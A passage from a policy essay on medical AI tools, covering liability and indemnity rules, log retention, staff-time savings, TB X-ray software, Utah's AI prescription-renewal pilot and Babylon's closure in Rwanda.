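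The delay also affects compensation. Once the AI Act's safety rules apply, a family could use a breach of them to establish a presumption that the tool was defective. If the woman dies in early 2027, her family will be able to claim under the new liability directive, but not to establish the presumption this way, because the safety rules will not yet apply.

### Who pays in the United Kingdom

In England, the family would normally claim against the NHS organisation rather than the nurse, as Kennedys' *Legal liabilities and indemnities in healthcare relating to COVID-19* explains. A state scheme, the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, would pay any damages and legal costs. A similar scheme covers general practice. The family would still have to prove that no responsible body of nurses would have supported the nurse's decision, and that the decision caused the death.

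COVID-19 created gaps in these arrangements because the NHS used retired doctors, new contractors and staff working outside their usual jobs. Section 11 of the *Coronavirus Act 2020* allows the government to cover negligence claims arising from the care or diagnosis of people with suspected coronavirus. It also allows cover for someone who fills in for a colleague who is ill or has moved to coronavirus work. The power applies only where no other indemnity does.

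NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, explains in *Clinical Negligence Scheme for Coronavirus* that providers did not have to join the resulting scheme because approved contracts, including some with private companies, automatically came with cover. If a contractor had employed the nurse in this case, the scheme could have paid for her negligence.

Unlike immunity, an indemnity still lets the family sue. If they win, the state pays the compensation instead of the nurse. The Act covers only coronavirus, so Parliament would have to create a similar power for another disease if existing schemes left gaps.

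In England, a claim against the developer is harder to win. Section 11 covers breaches of a duty of care in providing health services, not claims that software was defective. The family could sue the company for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but that Act came from the EU's old rules and does not clearly cover software supplied online. Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU's new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A family in Belfast could therefore have a stronger claim than one in Liverpool over the same app.

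### Logs and call recordings as evidence

In any country, the family needs to know what the tool asked, what the woman answered and what it advised. A useful log would include the time, the exact wording on her screen, the software version, the summary the nurse saw and how long the nurse had it open. If the nurse had phoned her, a recording would be better evidence than notes. For example, one of the men in the NHS 111 investigation described laboured breathing to a clinician, who recorded no difficulty breathing.

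The hospital should have to keep the tool's replies, because an LLM's replies may be impossible to reproduce later. Anonymous records like those of the Boston chatbot protect privacy but make it hard for a family to find one patient's records. Without those records, the only proof of the tool's advice may be a screenshot on the patient's phone.

Logs can also help the defendants. They might show that the woman reported no other illnesses, or that she got instructions from the tool to call again if her breathing got worse but did not call.

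If the logs are missing, an American family would find it very hard to prove wilful misconduct, because they need details before they can demand documents. In the EU, a company that withholds logs after a court order risks a presumption that its tool was defective. A company that never kept logs could say it has nothing to disclose, although an EU family could then argue that the lack of logs made a defect excessively difficult to prove.

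The AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, where the logs are under their control. That is too short for liability claims, since a family generally has three years to bring one under the liability directive. A hospital could delete the woman's conversation after seven months without breaking the six-month rule, before her family had spoken to a lawyer. An emergency triage service should keep its logs for longer, even though this means storing more sensitive health data securely.

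### Should an emergency bring immunity?

Most European countries have no specific rules on who is liable when AI harms a patient. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) reports that only 8% of the 50 countries that responded to its survey had liability standards for AI in health care, while half had introduced AI chatbots for patients. In countries without such standards, patients can still sue under ordinary negligence and product law, but it is unclear how courts will apply those laws to AI. In the same survey, 86% of countries called legal uncertainty the main barrier to adopting AI.

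Supporters of immunity would say that a new epidemic leaves no time to resolve this uncertainty. When nobody understands the disease, a supplier cannot estimate how many sick people its tool will miss, so it may be unable to buy insurance and may decide not to offer the tool. Volunteers and retired clinicians may also refuse to help if one mistake could ruin them.

Fear of lawsuits can also make triage worse by pushing companies towards over-triage, where the tool sends too many patients to clinicians. A company can expect a lawsuit from the family of someone its tool missed, but hardly ever from a patient who waited longer because of the extra referrals.

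But immunity weakens the incentives to keep the tool safe. A hospital that saves nurses' time by keeping patients at home, and pays no damages when one of those patients dies, has less reason to check whether its threshold is safe. The company has less reason to test the tool or fix it quickly. Barring lawsuits also removes one way for a health service to find out that its tool is failing, because lawsuits bring out internal records. And injured patients bear the losses from a policy meant to benefit everybody.

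The argument that suppliers need immunity before they will take part seems weaker for triage software than for vaccines. Few companies can make a vaccine, and each may supply it to hundreds of millions of healthy people. In 2020 hospitals quickly bought triage tools or, as in Boston, built their own. Some suppliers may have assumed that the PREP Act protected them, but companies were clearly willing to offer triage tools even though many of the tools had no FDA clearance and so no secure claim to immunity.

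For triage tools, a state indemnity like England's is the better model, as long as it also covers developers. Suppliers could start work without fear of being bankrupted by claims, and families could still be compensated. The government should be able to recover the money from a company that hid a known fault or failed to keep logs, since otherwise the company would have as little reason to be careful as it does under immunity. The indemnity should also cover harm from missed or delayed treatment, which the American fund is poorly designed to do.

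Its weakness is that somebody has to fund it. A government that cannot pay its Ebola workers on time probably cannot compensate patients either, so donors who bring triage software into an epidemic in such a country should set aside money for patients the software harms.

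## When does a machine replace a clinician, and when does it only assist?

A health service that accepts the legal risk of an automated tool usually hopes to need fewer staff in return. That hope is reasonable for a few tasks. Software can take over reading chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening, and Utah is testing whether software can renew routine prescriptions. Most other tools help clinicians with only part of a job, and some create more work than they save.

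### Calculating net staff time

The calculation is simple, though few suppliers publish it:

*net staff time = (cases × minutes saved per case) − supervision − upkeep − extra care*

Extra care means the appointments, visits and admissions that would not have happened without the tool.

Take an invented service that texts 1,000 infected people at home every day, and assume the following:

- A nurse's routine call takes 6 minutes.
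- 40 people a day trigger an alert, and each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes.
- 60 people a day do not reply, and tracing each of them takes 10 minutes.
- Enrolling patients, correcting phone numbers and maintaining the software takes 5 hours a day.
- The texts lead to 10 clinic or hospital visits a day, at 2 staff hours each.

The answer then depends on what the nurses would have done without the texts:

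| Staff hours per day | Nurses were phoning everyone | Nurses were phoning the 300 at highest risk | Nurses were phoning nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine calls avoided | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Alerts and silent patients | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Upkeep | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Extra care | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Net staff time | 75 | −5 | −45 |

If nurses had phoned everyone, they would have found the same 10 people, so none of those visits is extra. The middle column shows the case in which nurses phoned only the 300, assuming they would have found five of the 10.

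Even the saving of 75 hours could disappear if the number of alerts rose. For one day, COVID Watch, the texting service in Philadelphia, asked about more symptoms, and its calls rose nearly tenfold. Ten times as many alerts here would take 100 hours instead of 10, turning the saving into a loss of 15 hours.

A service that takes more staff time than it saves can still be worthwhile. In the last column, 45 staff hours a day get 10 people to a clinic or hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home. But that service complements clinicians rather than replacing them, and a hospital that starts one during a surge has to find the 45 hours somewhere.

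### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Official support for replacing clinicians with machines is clearest in tuberculosis screening. Since 2021, WHO has advised that software may interpret chest X-rays "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, but WHO kept it in a 2025 guideline. WHO approved six such products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

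A technician takes the X-ray and the software gives it a score, for example from 0 to 100. Anyone whose score is above a chosen threshold has a laboratory test for the bacterium, usually on a sputum sample. Scott and colleagues (2025) note that studies have found the software about as accurate as expert readers, or better.

EMJ's *CAD Chest X-Ray for Tuberculosis Diagnosis* describes a comparison on 498 X-rays from people with symptoms. Its percentages imply that about 17 of them had tuberculosis that a laboratory test confirmed:

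| Reader | X-rays flagged | Confirmed cases found, of about 17 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 81 | 13 | 68 |
| Radiologist A | 50 | 11 | 39 |
| Radiologist B | 99 | 13 | 86 |

The software's sensitivity was 76.5%, against 64.7% for radiologist A, a difference of two patients. That is too few to conclude that the software is better, but it clearly performed in the same range as the two radiologists.

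The design of the screening matters as much as accuracy. A false alarm leads to one laboratory test, which corrects the error, but the process has no such check for missed cases. The two radiologists also missed cases, though, and a patient who keeps coughing may come back.

The software is harder to use for screening whole communities, where few people are ill. If 50 people in 10,000 had tuberculosis and the software kept the same accuracy, it would find about 38 of them and raise about 1,400 false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce laboratory testing but miss more cases. Scott and colleagues note that nobody has settled on a threshold for this use.

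The software's main drawback, according to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, is that it looks only for tuberculosis. It may clear a patient with a tumour that a radiologist would see and report. The experts who advised WHO had no data on how well such products distinguish between lung diseases. That gap would matter in an epidemic of a new pneumonia, because a low tuberculosis score doesn't indicate whether someone has the new disease.

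Automated X-ray reading saves staff time in a city hospital, where someone already reads the X-rays. In a district that has never had a radiologist, it saves no time but does work that nobody was doing, which may be more valuable than saving hours. The district still needs people to take the X-rays, collect the sputum and treat the patients.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's pilot goes further, because the software makes a decision that the law normally reserves for a licensed professional. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic, a health-technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list ranges from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner, and excludes controlled drugs. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose.

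The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database for more recent prescriptions. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise a doctor takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

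Human review is meant to shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the company for these renewals, or its professional-conduct rules against doctors who act only as the named prescriber. It did not waive patients' right to sue. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it will not step in.

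TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and referred the other 280 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They considered 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious.

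Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after about seven months, so a doctor was reviewing every case. At that stage it can hardly have saved doctors any time. If the same proportions held in phase three, doctors would handle the 280 referrals and check 36 to 72 of the renewals, roughly a third of the original number, though the referrals would be the harder cases. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. That makes the task look safe to automate, but it also means that each automated renewal may save only a minute or two.

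### Why agreement with doctors is weak evidence

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal. This was a good answer for phase one, but the board objected mainly to the later phases.

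The American College of Physicians (2026) made the sharper criticism that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. This seems right, because the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the doctor would not know about it either, and the two would agree. Doctors who review a recommendation can also defer to it too readily (automation bias).

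The results also include a higher figure of 97%. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and the 97% counts every case that either doctor approved. A second opinion can therefore only raise the figure, whereas a safety check would normally treat a concern from either doctor as a reason to look harder. However, the second doctor usually thought the first had asked for too much, and according to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the 9% is therefore ordinary disagreement among doctors.

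Utah has set a stricter standard for a later pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The Doctronic agreement lists what to measure but sets no pass mark. If the two pilots measure doctors' agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91% and the 97% would both fall below the thresholds set for Legion.

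Even perfect agreement in phase one would leave rare harms undetected. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be above 1 in 100. After about three months, Utah had heard of no serious incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy status report).

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law professor, raised further problems in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises them: the evidence before launch was limited, there were no plans for an independent evaluation, and doctors often use an expiring prescription to bring a patient in for a check-up. The main earlier study that Doctronic cited covered 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the company's founders were among its authors.

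The state has since responded to some of this by starting an independent evaluation, removing one drug, tightening the rules on health records and continuity of care, and putting Mello on an advisory group. It has also expanded quickly. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the state had pilots with four companies and two large health systems had signed on. It would have been wiser to finish the evaluation first, because the new pilots will repeat any weakness in the original pilot's design.

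### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has tried harder than most countries to relieve a staff shortage with robots, because its population is ageing fast and care homes cannot fill their posts. In 2021, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied how robots affected staffing in these homes. Homes that chose to buy robots may have differed from the others in many ways, so the researchers used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate the effect. They found that robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made staff easier to keep, which means the robots complemented staff rather than replacing them. Buying robots probably would not have let a home manage with fewer people, but it may have helped a home that was losing staff to exhaustion.

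*The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics* (McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler, 2024) cites evidence that robots designed to move care home residents increased staff workload. Homes stopped using robots meant to entertain residents because the robots became boring.

A lifting robot can save staff time overall, even if it makes each move slower, by preventing injuries. Suppose two care workers can move a resident by hand in 2 minutes, which takes 4 minutes of staff time. With a robot, one worker fetches it, straps the resident in, makes the move and puts the robot back, which takes 7 minutes. The robot adds 3 minutes of staff time per move. But if a back injury keeps a care worker off work for four weeks, the care home loses 160 hours, as much as the robot adds over 3,200 moves. At 20 moves a day, the robot would make up for the extra time if it prevented one such injury about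 every five months.

The same reasoning applies to slow robots that keep staff away from infection, although nobody has measured how many infections they prevent.

### Company figures for calling agents

Companies now sell voice agents that call patients about appointments, medicines and chronic illness. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) report more than 115 million interactions between patients and the AI agents of their employer, Hippocratic AI. They give the system a clinical safety score of 99.9% over more than 10 million real calls.

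If that score is the share of calls without a safety error, the remaining 0.1% is about 10,000 calls. Whether that is alarming depends on what the calls were for. An agent is unlikely to hurt anyone by booking an appointment, so a large number of such calls can hide a high error rate in the few where a mistake could do harm. A health service should ask for the error rate among patients who needed a nurse.

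Mukherjee and colleagues report that errors in passing patients to a human fell from 7.4% with the main model alone to 0.07% with the full system, in which more than 30 other models check the conversation. A reduction is believable, since independent checks catch mistakes, but the size of the drop is less certain because the company audited its own product. The company also compared its system with a general-purpose model, but used GPT-4o, which is old by 2026.

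The number of calls a machine makes doesn't measure how much work it saves nurses, because many may be calls that no clinic would have paid a nurse to make.

There is little independent evidence on tools in everyday use. Harrison and Evans (2026) screened 5,400 records for reports of AI in public-health practice in high-income countries, excluding outbreaks, and found eight. Most did not evaluate effectiveness robustly, and the results were mixed.

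### Conditions for substitution

A machine replaces a clinician only when a case can safely end without one. The right answer therefore cannot depend on something only a clinician would notice. Either a later step must catch the machine's errors, or those errors must do little harm. Clinicians must be free to take the cases that are too hard for the machine. Somebody must have tested the machine on the disease that patients have now. It also needs electricity, a network, legal permission, and patients who are willing to use it, because otherwise staff will still have to do the work.

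How much harm an error does depends largely on how soon someone checks the patient again. An automated call that asks about symptoms twice a day can correct its mistake within 12 hours, but a prescription renewed by mistake can run for 90 days. That hardly matters with vitamin E, but with a blood thinner it can cause a serious bleed, so Utah could sensibly limit renewals of the riskier drugs to 30 days. Refusing a renewal is also an error if a patient who needs the blood thinner runs out and has a stroke.

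The table compares the two cases above with the script that England's coronavirus telephone service used in 2020:

| Condition | Tuberculosis X-rays | Utah renewals | England's 2020 script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable task | Yes, except for other lung diseases | Mostly, but a renewal can prompt a check-up | No, because other illnesses mattered |
| Errors caught or cheap | False alarms yes, missed cases often not | Partly, by pharmacists and the next renewal | Only if the caller rang again |
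| Staffed escalation | Needs a laboratory and a clinic | Company doctors | Long queues |
| Tested on the present disease | Yes, but thresholds need local checks | Independent evaluation under way | No |
| Power and network | Needed for the X-ray machine | Usually available | Phone lines overloaded |
| Legal permission | Depends on the country | Temporary waiver | Yes |
| Patients accept it | Asks little of them | They choose to use it | Many followed the advice, some reluctantly |

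The conditions come partly from these three cases, so the same cases cannot also test them. South Korea's automated calls to people who might develop COVID-19 are a better test. The calls were a separate task, a later call could pick up a symptom that an earlier one missed, health-centre staff followed up anyone who reported a problem, and most people had a phone and answered it. As the conditions predict, the software saved labour by taking over calls that staff had been making. But nobody published how many ill people it missed, so its safety has not been shown.

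A tool can meet six of the seven conditions and still be unsafe. Congo's automated Ebola tests did a separate task, small hospitals could run them, and doctors trusted the results. But the tests missed the outbreak because they had been designed for a different species of the virus.

Most of the other tools cannot replace a clinician because they still need one with the patient. The nursing robot TRINA could not do enough of a nurse's job for the nurse to stay out of the room. The Kenyan software checks clinical officers' notes, but an officer still sees every patient. Both tools were designed to assist clinicians, and better accuracy alone would not enable them to replace one.

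### Better than a clinician, or better than nothing?

Supporters of using tools that are worse than a clinician point to places that have no clinician. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and some counties have none. WHO argues that X-ray software could make access to tuberculosis care fairer. For a patient with no radiologist within a day's travel, a program that finds three in four cases is a large improvement.

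Doctors' organisations judge these tools against a physician's care. The American College of Physicians wants AI to "complement, not supplant" clinical judgement. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever a clinical decision lacks appropriate physician oversight. Both organisations represent doctors whose work the software might take, but they may still be right about the risk.

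Utah's officials have considered a third standard, which is what doctors ordinarily do. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should have access to a patient's full health record. It weighed the benefits of access against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. Ordinary practice is the fairest standard for a service that already exists, because it would be odd to require software to review every laboratory result if doctors renew the same drug without doing so. The risk is that a poor habit becomes the official standard when software could easily do better.

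The most serious objection to "better than nothing" is about time. Critics argue that a cheap tool entrenches second-class care, because once a poor district has an app, its government feels less pressure to send a nurse. Suppose a district has 100 serious illnesses a year. With no local care, 30 of these patients reach a distant hospital in time. A tool would get 70 of them there, and a nurse 90. Over ten years, the number of patients who get help in time depends on when the nurse arrives:

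| What happens | Patients helped in time |
|---|---|
| No tool, and a nurse arrives after 2 years | 780 |
| Tool, and a nurse arrives after 2 years | 860 |
| Tool, and a nurse arrives after 6 years | 780 |
| Tool that closes after 3 years, and a nurse arrives after 6 years | 660 |

The tool helps 80 more people if hiring goes as planned, but a four-year delay in hiring cancels that gain. Such a delay is plausible in much of Africa, where hundreds of thousands of trained health workers have no job. People there go without care partly because of a decision not to pay for posts, and spending money on software could make that decision easier to repeat.

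"No care" also seldom means that patients do nothing. In the example, 30 of the 100 reach a hospital by themselves. If the tool caught only 20 and the other 80 believed its reassurance, the district would be better off without it. A health service therefore has to find out what patients would do without the tool, and the tool has to produce better results than that.

The argument that an inferior tool is better than no care is strongest in the first weeks of an epidemic, when no government can train nurses fast enough and patients who call might otherwise get no answer. It weakens every month after that. A ministry that adopts such a tool in an emergency should announce at the start when it will stop using it or what hiring will accompany it. Critics are right that temporary measures tend to stay, but that is a reason to set an end date rather than reject the tool.

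### Babylon's closure in Rwanda

Babyl, a mobile-phone consultation service in Rwanda, was a real case like the one in the last row of that table. Babylon, a London digital-health company, launched it in 2016. More than two million people registered, in a country of about 13 million, and in 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement with the company. Nurses and doctors did most of the work by phone, so Babyl was more a telephone clinic than an automated one. Babylon ran out of money in 2023 and the Rwandan service closed, with about seven years of the agreement left.

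Babylon's patients in Rwanda lost their service because of decisions the company made for other markets, where it had expanded expensively. The closure had little to do with whether Rwandans found the service useful. In the invented district, a closure like this leaves 120 fewer people helped than if the tool had never been introduced, because the government put off hiring a nurse while the tool was working.

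Automation can make this dependence worse. If a telephone clinic closes, another employer in the country can hire its nurses, but if a supplier withdraws its software, the country may lose that method of sorting patients unless the contract says otherwise. A ministry can protect itself by owning the phone number and patient records, securing the right to keep running the software if the supplier fails, and keeping enough trained staff to answer the calls for a few weeks. These protections cost money and belong under upkeep in the calculation of net staff time.

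Rwanda now has a practical reason to insist on them, because it is the first country in Horizon1000, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme for primary care clinics. The programme again relies on a foreign company's technology, and its funding has been announced only until 2028.
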